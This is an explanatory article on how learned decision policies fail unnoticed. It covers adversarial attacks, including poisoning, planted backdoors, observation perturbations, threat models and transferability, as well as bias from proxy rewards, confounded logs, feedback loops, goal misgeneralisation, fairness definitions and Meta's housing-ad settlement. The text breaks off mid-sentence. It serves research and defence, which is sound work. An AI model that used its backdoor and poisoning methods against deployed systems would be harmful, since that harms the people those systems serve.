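# Adversarial attacks and captured bias in learned decision policies deployed in the real world

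## Learned policies and the two ways they fail unnoticed

A learned decision policy is a program that chooses actions using a rule it learned from data or trial and error, rather than one a programmer wrote. It might decide how many units of a product to reorder, which driver to send to a passenger, or how far to turn a wheel, based on a reading of the current situation. Most such programs come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome and shifts toward actions that score better, or from imitation learning, in which it copies recorded demonstrations by an expert. Engineers mostly judge the finished policy by its average score, which can stay high even when the policy performs systematically worse for some people or in some situations than its designers intended, or when someone has made it fail when a chosen signal appears.

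Policies of this kind run at large scale in 2026, often inside commercial systems that customers never notice. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of October 2025 a single learned policy reorders stock for every product Alibaba sells on its Tmall shopping platform, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads. In a 160-day live test, it raised conversions by 4.7% in one provincial market and 8.7% in another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists field uses at YouTube (video recommendations), Meta (bidding on behalf of advertisers, a separate system from the controller that adjusts who sees Meta's ads) and the ride-hailing firm DiDi (dispatch). It also lists a cooling trial at two commercial sites and the training of language models, which now also work as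 agents. The published experiments behind those entries date from 2019 to 2023. Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). They completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Ride counts measure the public's exposure to automated driving, not how much of the driving is learned.

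The learned part is usually small. According to Rawat, DiDi uses conventional matching software to assign drivers every two seconds, and uses reinforcement learning only to estimate what a driver's future position will be worth.

### States, actions and returns

A small wheeled robot that delivers parcels along a town's pavements can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and battery, the pedestrians, and the colour of the crossing light. The *observation* is the data from the robot's sensors, which can be incomplete or wrong. A child behind a parked van is part of the state but does not appear in the camera image. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as turning left or stopping. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *policy*, written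 π, is the rule that maps observations to actions, often by giving each action a probability.

Researchers combine these parts into a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R gives the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Because sensors miss part of the state, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Strictly, a policy in that setting should use the whole history of observations, though most formulas show only the latest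 one.

The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over one episode, here one delivery. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected return,

E[Σ γ^t r_t],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E averages over everything random in the town and in the policy.

Some invented numbers show what this objective does. Let the robot receive −1 for each minute on the road and +20 on arrival, with γ = 0.9. The route through the market square takes three minutes and returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87. The route along the canal takes five minutes and returns 7.71. Now suppose that one trip in ten through the square ends at minute 2 in a collision, for which the designer has set a reward of −50. Such a trip returns −42.4, the average for the square drops to 6.44, and the best policy takes the canal. Set the collision at −30 instead and the square wins again, 8.06 to 7.71. The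 pedestrians are in the same danger in both cases. (Averages like 6.44 and 7.71 are Q-values: Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many training algorithms work by estimating them.)

Real designers face the same choice with less information. A retailer would like to penalise lost sales, but it cannot count the customers who wanted something that was out of stock. According to Xie and colleagues, Alibaba therefore trains its policy on a weighted mix of two things it can measure, the share of days that end in a stockout and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. A measurable stand-in like this is called a *proxy reward*. Designers also choose the discount factor, γ. Meta's bidding system, according to Rawat, takes a step every minute with γ = 0.9998, so a reward one day away still counts for about 75% of its value. A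 system at the shopping site Taobao takes daily steps with γ = 0.5, so tomorrow's reward counts half as much as today's.

### How a policy differs from a classifier

A policy's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next. If a robot wrongly veers onto grass, its next camera image shows grass, and perhaps nobody drove it across grass during training.

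A learned policy also gets a different kind of feedback from a supervised model. *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of lecture slides from Marmara University, explains that supervised learning receives the correct action whatever the learner did, whereas evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken. Sutton, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, adds that this feedback often comes late. For example, a robot that hits someone may receive a reward of −50, but that number doesn't identify the turn it should have taken a minute earlier. Auditors face the same problem, since they may have no record of the correct actions to compare with the policy's individual decisions.

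In imitation learning, a policy's actions can be checked against the expert's, but only in the states the expert visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the resulting error. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate e in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps the policy has T chances to leave the expert's path, each with probability about e, and after leaving it may go wrong at each of up to T remaining steps. Its extra loss relative to the expert is therefore at most T²e. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, a classifier would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 predictions, while the bound on the policy's extra loss is 10. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

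The harm from a policy's mistakes depends on whether they are recoverable. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and e measures the policy's error on the states it reaches itself, then the extra cost over T steps is at most uTe. Ross and colleagues built their DAgger algorithm around this fact. DAgger runs the partly trained policy, has the expert label the states it reaches with the right action, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset.

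Later theory treats discrete and continuous actions separately. When actions are discrete, such as words or chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps, and a suitable training loss can sometimes remove the growth altogether. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances on its own. In the paper's experiments, policies that committed to several actions at once, or sampled actions from a richer distribution, did much better on the same hard system, which suggests ways to avoid the problem. The risk of compounding errors therefore varies and needs to be measured in each case. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly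 recommends tracing imitation failures to gaps in data coverage, training choices and changed conditions, rather than to supervised learning itself.

In both kinds of failure discussed next, a small cause can therefore have a large effect. For example, one wrong action at a junction may determine the rest of the trip.

### Captured bias and adversarial attack

Captured bias is a systematic, unintended tilt in a policy's actions that the policy has picked up from its data, reward or environment. Unlike noise, it does not average out over many decisions. A robot that consistently avoids staircases does not have captured bias if its makers intended that behavior.

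Suppose 80% of the robot's orders come from the town centre and 20% from a hillside district. One policy earns an average return of 8 in both places. Another earns 9 in the centre and 4 in the hillside district, perhaps because its training trips rarely went there. Both policies average 8 overall. The overall return is a weighted sum over groups, so nobody can work out each group's return from it alone.

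Rawat recounts a cleaner case from the YouTube work, a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The older system that produced the logs had shown the worst item most often (10 times in 55) and the best item least often (once in 55). A learner trained on those logs without correction chose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past exposure. That works out to under 5% of choices for the best item and about 14% for each of the two in the middle. With a correction for past exposure, the learner found the best item.

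An average can hide a loss in one part of a live system. In a two-week test across five cities, DiDi's learned dispatcher raised driver income by 1.342% on average, weighted by calls. In one city, with about 4% of the calls, income fell by 0.739%. A drop that small in a small market may well be chance, and it does not prove bias. But even a 5% loss there would have left the average at about 1.2%.

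In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the policy's inputs, its training or its surroundings to make it act badly. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) separates attacks on *availability*, which ruin the system's general performance, from attacks on *integrity*, which cause a particular misbehaviour without disrupting normal operation. (It also includes attacks on privacy, such as copying a policy by watching it.) An availability attack on the robot would show up in its average return within days. An integrity attack that causes one collision in every thousand canal trips lowers that average from 7.71 to 7.66. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the attack depends on one and no test includes the trigger, the measured average does not change.

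Because nobody plans a bias, it appears in ordinary operation at whatever rate the data and the town produce. Enough ordinary trips will expose it if somebody sorts them by the right variable. An attacker chooses the circumstances, and can choose ones that ordinary trips never include. Ten times as much testing of the same kind therefore helps against bias but may do nothing against a careful attacker.

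The two failures differ in origin, but they can look the same from outside. Demontis and colleagues describe poisoned training that makes a car go astray only when it crosses a yellow car. The attacker plants nothing on the road afterwards, because yellow cars already appear in ordinary traffic. A car whose training data happened to contain too few yellow cars could have the same fault by accident, and an investigator could not tell from its behaviour alone which had happened. They would need the training data and a record of who had access to it. The answer matters because someone who planted one fault may have planted others.

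### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what they can change and by how much. A claim that a policy withstands attack has little meaning without a threat model. The table adapts the scheme of Demontis and colleagues and takes one target, the policy itself, from the list in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Question | Possible answer | For the delivery robot |
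|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | During training (poisoning) | Someone slips altered trips into the logs used for training |
| | During use | Someone interferes with a finished robot on the street |
| What does the attacker change? | Observations | A hacked camera feed hides an approaching cyclist |
| | Rewards | Fake delivery confirmations make bad routes score well |
| | Weights | A supplier edits the numbers inside the policy before sale |
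| | Other agents | A second robot moves in ways that make this one freeze |
| | The environment's dynamics | Someone greases a ramp so that the wheels slip |
| What does the attacker know? | White-box access | The policy's weights |
| | Black-box access | Not the weights; perhaps only how the robot behaves |

The answers to the three questions can be combined fairly freely, and the combination determines which defences are relevant. For example, protecting the training logs does not defend against a greased ramp.

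Schott and colleagues distinguish altered observations from altered dynamics. An altered observation leaves the true state unchanged, so it affects the trip only if it changes the action the policy picks at that step. Altered dynamics change the next state directly, whatever the policy does. A printed sticker on a wall doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a real object in the environment but works through the camera. The attacker needs no access to the sensors to use it.

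A *perturbation budget* ε usually limits the size of the change in an observation attack. The attacker may replace the observation o with any o′ such that ‖o′ − o‖ ≤ ε, which for a camera could mean shifting each pixel's brightness by at most ε. A small budget makes the change hard to notice, but it also excludes the sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

Terms for what an attacker knows vary between authors. White-box access usually means access to the policy's weights, and black-box access means working without them. Demontis and colleagues use stricter definitions. Their white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the reward, their black-box attacker knows nothing, and everyone in between is grey-box. An attacker who can film the robot but has never seen its weights is therefore black-box in the common usage and grey-box in theirs. They concede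 that the all-knowing attacker is often unrealistic but defend it as a worst-case test. It is a good test, but a search that finds no damaging attack may have missed one.

Keeping a policy's weights secret offers limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute policy that approximates the target, use full access to the substitute's weights to develop an attack, and then use the same attack on the original. Attacks often carry over, a property researchers call transferability.

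## How bias enters a policy through data, reward and feedback

A policy can become biased without an attacker. Its designers may reward something that undercounts certain people's needs, or train it on decisions that people made for reasons they never recorded. Once the policy is running, its choices also affect which data it collects next.

### A proxy that fits one group better than another

Nobody can count lost sales, so Alibaba's stock policy trains on stand-ins. A stand-in causes bias when its relation to the real goal differs between groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-documented case from American health care, a commercial risk score that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The software predicts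 one number from a year of insurance claims. In the health system studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th. The software does not use reinforcement learning, but a score with a threshold is a rule that maps observations to actions, and the quantity the software learns to predict plays much the same part as a reward.

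That quantity was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their later costs and health. The score looked fair by cost but not by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

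The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the clinic. Excluding race from the software's inputs did not help, because even an accurate forecast of cost was a biased forecast of need. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

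A count of conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the record. So the team also checked blood pressure and laboratory values. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The share of Black patients among those ranked highest depended heavily on the training label. The team trained three new models in the same way on different labels and compared the top 3% of patients under each. That group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The patients ranked highest by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the model trained on total cost, so the switch made the model somewhat less accurate on cost. The manufacturer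 then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw from the same score bands. A later method, AEquity, aims to detect biased labels before anyone builds the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that AEquity identified the least biased of the three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

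Reinforcement learning could make a proxy like this worse. A risk score only forecasts cost. A policy that earns reward for lowering cost can also change it, for instance by steering patients away from care, and the patients easiest to steer away may be those who already struggle to get it. (Language models trained on human ratings have a related problem when the raters share a prejudice.)

### Logged decisions and the reasons behind them

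Hospitals cannot let an untrained policy experiment on patients, so medical researchers often use *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on logged decisions without letting it act. The logs often omit doctors' reasons for those decisions.

The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They described each four-hour block of a patient's stay with 48 variables and grouped similar blocks into states. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later study of how the system's advice affects doctors, reports 750 states. Each action combined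 one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The system received a reward if the patient survived to 90 days and a penalty if the patient died.

On a separate database of 79,073 admissions, the team estimated the learned policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the system's suggestions. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

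No patient had received treatment from the new policy, so the team had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated. They used *importance sampling*, which gives each recorded patient a weight equal to the product, over all steps, of

π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_doctors(a_t | s_t).

Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's choices get more weight, and the weights become extreme over a long stay. Suppose the new policy always picks a single action and doctors chose that action half the time, independently at each of 18 steps (72 hours). One patient in 262,144 would match at every step, so the expected number of matches among 79,073 admissions is 0.3. If the new policy gives the other actions some probability, more patients stay in the calculation, but the estimate can still depend on very few of them.

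Even a perfect match would not solve the problem of missing reasons, which statisticians call *confounding*. For example, 100 patients might look identical in the record, while a doctor at the bedside can tell that 50 of them are doing badly. A drug cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in the sicker half and from 15% to 10% in the healthier half. Doctors give it to 45 of the sicker patients and 5 of the healthier ones. About 37% of treated patients die, compared with 18.5% of untreated ones, so a learner with only the record would conclude that the drug doubles mortality, although it lowers the risk in both groups.

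Confounding of this simple kind would have pushed the AI Clinician towards less vasopressor, but it recommended more. Another error may have pushed it the other way. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that offline learners tend to overestimate the value of actions that are scarce in their data. Training picks the action with the highest estimated value, and estimates for rare actions are the noisiest, so the chosen action is often a rare one that a few patients happened to survive. If the policy could try that action during training, the poor result would correct the estimate. The AI Clinician had at most about 246,000 training blocks for estimating 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of 13 per combination. High vasopressor doses had fewer than that in many states, since doctors mostly avoid the drugs.

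*A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found a similar tendency in other sepsis policies. Doctors gave no treatment about 25% of the time, and every learned policy made that choice less often. We can't tell from these frequencies alone whether the difference is an artefact of scarce data or a real improvement on current practice.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions. But this pulls the policy back towards what doctors did, including any errors or biases in their decisions. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) also points out that a rarely given action is not necessarily unsafe.

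A policy that copies doctors too faithfully can be dangerous. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) studied records that include patients in palliative care, whose doctors had deliberately reduced blood-pressure support. Policies trained on those records learned to recommend less support in situations where guidelines call for more. Scoring how closely a policy matches the recorded doses cannot catch this error, because doctors did give those doses. The paper instead uses "counterfactual clinical audits" and reports that reweighting the data and shielding the policy from the palliative signal suppressed the error, which standard designs failed to do.

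Critics of the AI Clinician raised the general problem early. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* looked beyond the average value and examined the treatments the system suggested for individual patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded to the attention by giving further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their original paper had already called for prospective trials.

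Later work has not removed the doubt. Confounding can also enter through the reward, according to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which tested offline learning on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and under a classic theorem, certain additions leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee fails if the reward reflects patients' pre-treatment chances of recovery. The paper offers a six-step checklist, which nobody has yet validated on outside data. A review of sepsis tools, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, observes that these models assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and advises treating most of their outputs as hypotheses. It seems right to treat the AI Clinician's 84.5 as a hypothesis too.

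### Feedback from the policy's own actions

A policy usually learns outcomes only where it acts. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a police department records few incidents in places it doesn't patrol. If the policy then retrains on its own records, an early error can sustain itself.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this feedback with an urn of coloured balls, one colour per district. Each day the police department draws a ball at random and sends its patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds an incident, the department adds another ball of that colour, which makes a return visit more likely. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same urn as a common way to model self-reinforcing processes in resource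 allocation, social networks and recommendation.

The effect is clearest under a simpler rule, where a department has one patrol and always sends it to the district with more recorded incidents. Two districts have equal crime, but for historical reasons their records show 60 and 40 incidents. The patrol finds one incident a day. After 50 days the records are 110 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 73%. After 300 days it would be 90%. Every entry is accurate, and an auditor who checked the department's forecasts against its records would find the forecasts confirmed every day.

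With the urn's random draw, and one incident on every visit to either district, the expected share stays at 60%. The share in any single run may drift up or down, but no mechanism returns it to the true 50%. If visits to one district turn up incidents even slightly more often than visits to the other, the first district's share tends to 100% in the long run.

The fix is to account for where the patrol went. Suppose the patrol visits the second district on 10 of the 50 days. The records are then 100 and 50, still two to one, but the department can divide the new incidents by the visits and get one per visit in both districts. Under the original rule, the patrol never visited the second district, so the department had no rate to calculate. Rawat's YouTube example worked because the old system had shown even the best item once, which provided data for the correction. Incidents that residents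 report also weaken the loop, as long as people in both districts are equally willing to call.

Visits made to gather information subject people in the second district to extra patrols. A hospital would need consent and a trial before it varied treatments at random to gather the same kind of information.

### Shortcuts

A policy sometimes learns the wrong rule even when the reward is right and the data are accurate, because the wrong rule fits the training situations as well as the right one.

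In imitation learning, *causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on inputs that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. An imitator can predict the driver's braking from the light without learning anything about pedestrians. When it drives alone, no human brakes to turn on the light, so the imitator lacks the cue it learned to follow. The paper reports the same effect in Atari games when the expert's previous action is printed on the screen. The imitator matches the recordings better but plays worse. The proposed remedy is to train policies on many different subsets of the inputs, then use a few expert queries or trial episodes to pick the right subset.

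In the corresponding failure in reinforcement learning, called *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its reward measured. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a running and jumping game that rewards collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. In another game, agents were rewarded for opening chests and trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful and chests were few, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

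This failure differs from a bad proxy because an auditor could read the reward function in either game and find nothing wrong with it. The failure becomes a bias between groups when the misleading cue is more common in one place than another. If most of the delivery robot's training streets had painted kerbs, it might learn to follow paint and then perform badly in a hillside district where the kerbs are unpainted. A strong learned response to one pattern can resemble a planted backdoor, and some researchers call it a "natural" trojan.

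Testing can find a shortcut only if it separates the cue from the goal, for example by covering the brake light or moving the coin. More tests on the original levels would find no problem.

### Three definitions of a fair policy

To measure bias between groups, an auditor must define what should be equal. Researchers have adapted several such definitions from single predictions to sequences of decisions.

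*Group parity in actions*, also called statistical or demographic parity, requires that members of groups g and h receive the favourable action equally often:

P(a = 1 | g) = P(a = 1 | h).

Meta's fairness measure for ad delivery is related to this one. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, compute it over a period of recent decisions, because a policy may handle one applicant at a time and have nobody to compare. The length of the period matters, since a policy can show parity over a year but treat groups very unequally in a single month. A stricter variant, equal opportunity, compares only people who deserved the favourable action, which requires knowing who they were. A company learns this only about the applicants it hires.

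*Return parity* compares how groups fare in the long run. If η_g(π) is the expected return for group g under policy π, return parity requires |η_g(π) − η_h(π)| ≤ ε for groups g and h, where ε here is the tolerated gap, not an attacker's budget. The reward has to measure benefit to the people concerned. If it measured a bank's profit instead, equal profit from two groups of borrowers would satisfy the formula even if one group benefited less than the other.

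*Counterfactual fairness* requires that an individual would have faced the same probability of each action had they belonged to another group, holding fixed the personal factors that group membership does not determine. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to repeated decisions, where group membership may have influenced a person's earlier states and treatment as well as their current state.

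Parity at each step need not produce parity over time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* by examining how a loan affects a borrower's credit score. In an invented example, repaying raises a score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so the score of a borrower who repays with probability p changes by 150p − 100 points on average. That is a gain of 35 points at p = 0.9 and a loss of 40 at p = 0.4. Group A has 60 strong applicants (p = 0.9) and 40 weak ones (p = 0.4), and group B has 30 strong and 70 weak.

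A bank that lends only to strong applicants raises the average score by 21 points in group A and 10.5 in group B. Suppose a rule then requires equal approval rates, and the bank meets it by approving 60 people in each group. Group B's 30 strong borrowers gain 1,050 points in total, but its 30 extra borrowers lose 1,200, so the group's average falls by 1.5. The rule leaves the two groups further apart the next year than they would have been without it. The same rule would help group B if defaults lowered scores less, or if the bank had been rejecting people who would have repaid. Liu and colleagues argued that a parity rule can improve a group's position, leave it unchanged or worsen it, and that predicting which will happen requires modeling the rule's effect.

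### What fair training costs

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train policies directly for fairness. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the methods vary widely in how much they reduce the policy's return.

FAReL, the framework from Cimpean and colleagues, trains a single network to learn many policies, each with a different balance between performance and fairness, and the people responsible choose among them after training. The researchers tested it on simulated hiring, with applicants drawn from Belgian population statistics, and on card-fraud detection across two continents. They report fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. In hiring, though, policies trained for performance alone already scored close to perfect on every group measure, so this was an easy test of group fairness. Those policies did worse on individual fairness, which means treating similar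 people similarly, and training for it lowered performance.

The fraud test was harder. Policies with almost the same performance differed greatly in how they treated the two continents. A company in that position could choose a much fairer policy for very little money, but only if it measured fairness.

Wang and colleagues change the data instead of the objective. Their motivating example is PowerED, a trial where a learned policy decided each week whether a patient at risk from opioids received a short recorded call, a longer one, or 20 minutes with a counsellor. The policy relied on self-reported pain. They cite research that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain. Hispanic patients could therefore miss out on counselling even if ethnicity is not an input to the policy.

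Their method estimates how a patient's state depends on group, previous state and previous treatment, and treats the remainder as belonging to the individual. Suppose that, other things equal, group H reports an average pain of 3 and group K an average of 5. A patient in H who reports 4 and a patient in K who reports 6 are both one point above average, but a policy that assigns a counsellor at 5 or above would help only the second. Preprocessing gives both patients the same pair of values, 4 and 6, which are the reports expected from either patient in group H and in group K. A policy that uses the pair must therefore treat them alike. The calculation assumes that the individual part adds to the group part. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy approaches the best return available to any counterfactually fair policy, which may be lower than the best return overall. They also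 report much fairer access to counselling on the PowerED data.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the training objective of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The penalty grows with past differences in reward between groups and with the differences the policy predicts. In a harvesting game where some agents move more slowly than others, the penalty made rewards more equal but lowered them for everyone, by similar proportions for slow and fast agents.

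*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained policy without retraining it. The method scores outcomes with a welfare function that ranks the parties from worst-off to best-off and gives the worst-off the largest weight. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and two parties have accumulated 10 and 2. Giving the next unit to the worse-off party scores 5.1, while giving it to the other scores 4.7. The right action therefore depends on what each party has already received, even when the current situation is identical. A policy that uses only the current situation cannot be fair in this sense, so the method adds a small network that tracks the running totals and shifts the policy's action probabilities.

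The harvesting experiment, whose "parties" are four types of crop, gives unusually clear figures for the loss. A lower coefficient of variation (CV) means more equality.

| Policy | Total reward | CV | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained for total reward | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same policy, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained for welfare | 483 | 0.28 | 52 | 203 |

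Training for welfare reduced the total reward by 31% and clearly improved the result for the worst crop. The later adjustment raised the total but left the worst crop with almost nothing. This increase is odd for a fairness adjustment and suggests that the original policy had settled on one crop without finding the best harvest. Measured against a total of 804 instead, the reduction from training for welfare was 40%. With another algorithm, A2C, training for welfare did not improve equality. The adjustment worked better in a second environment with two animal species, where it gave the most balanced populations of any method at a competitive total reward.

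### The dispute over definitions

No method can satisfy every definition of fairness, partly because some definitions conflict mathematically. Suppose 20% of transactions from one continent are fraudulent and 5% from another. A policy flags 80% of the frauds and 10% of the genuine transactions in both places, so honest customers are equally likely to be flagged on either continent. But 67% of flags on the first continent are correct, and only 30% on the second. Equalising those percentages while still catching 80% of frauds in both places would mean flagging honest customers at different rates.

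The same conflict arose in the public argument over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica accused the score of discrimination because its error rates differed by race, and the developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both conditions except in special cases. Both sides also relied on recorded offences, which can carry the bias of the people who recorded them. The risk score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters, because a given score corresponded to the same cost for both races but to different levels of illness.

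Supporters of counterfactual fairness argue that matching statistics across groups is an inadequate test of fairness, because the statistics do not show why the groups differ. Kusner and Loftus (2020) make this case in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, but concede that the main weakness of the causal approach is that many causal models can produce the same data, so choosing between them requires experiments or expert knowledge.

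In the pain example, if group H under-reports its pain, Wang and colleagues' adjustment gives its patients the counselling they need. If group H really has less pain, the same adjustment takes a counsellor's time from patients in group K who are worse off. The self-reports would look identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require measuring pain in another way.

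## A deployed policy audited for bias: Meta's ad delivery

Meta's delivery of housing ads on Facebook and Instagram is one of the best-documented cases of bias in a deployed policy. Outside researchers found the bias, the US government took legal action over it, and Meta trained a second policy to counteract it. A consulting firm then checked the results for the government, and a group of academics tested the system without Meta's help.

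### Skewed delivery under neutral targeting

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta decides which people in that audience see the ad. Researchers test Meta's part by buying *paired ads*, which run at the same time with the same budget and audience and differ only in what they offer. If one ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, neither the advertiser's targeting nor the hours when men and women are online can explain the gap.

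According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and found that ad delivery was skewed by gender and race. Later studies found skews in the delivery of job and education ads that may violate discrimination law.

Such a skew can arise without anyone intending it. Whenever space for an ad opens in a person's feed, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will click (or do whatever else the advertiser wants), plus a score for quality. If a housing advertiser bids $10 per click, and Meta's model estimates a 2% chance of a click for one user and 1% for another, the ad scores 20 cents for the first user and 10 cents for the second, leaving quality aside.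 If the best competing ad scores 15 cents in both auctions, only the first user sees the housing ad. A small difference in predicted interest can therefore determine who sees an ad, and if the predictions differ on average between men and women, the audience will too.

Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups, even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or ZIP code.

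### The settlement

The government's case began in August 2018 with a complaint at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed an agreed settlement the same day. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the suit alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to determine who received housing ads. ProPublica reported that this was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law.

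Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the law, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. Its harder obligation under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) was to build a system that would bring the audience that saw each housing ad closer, in sex and estimated race, to the audience eligible to see it. Meta named this the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and launched it for US housing ads in January 2023. The company's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads that October.

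### How Meta measures the disparity

"Variance" in this case does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the share of an ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for the delivered shares to match the eligible shares. (An impression is one showing of an ad to one person.) The formula is

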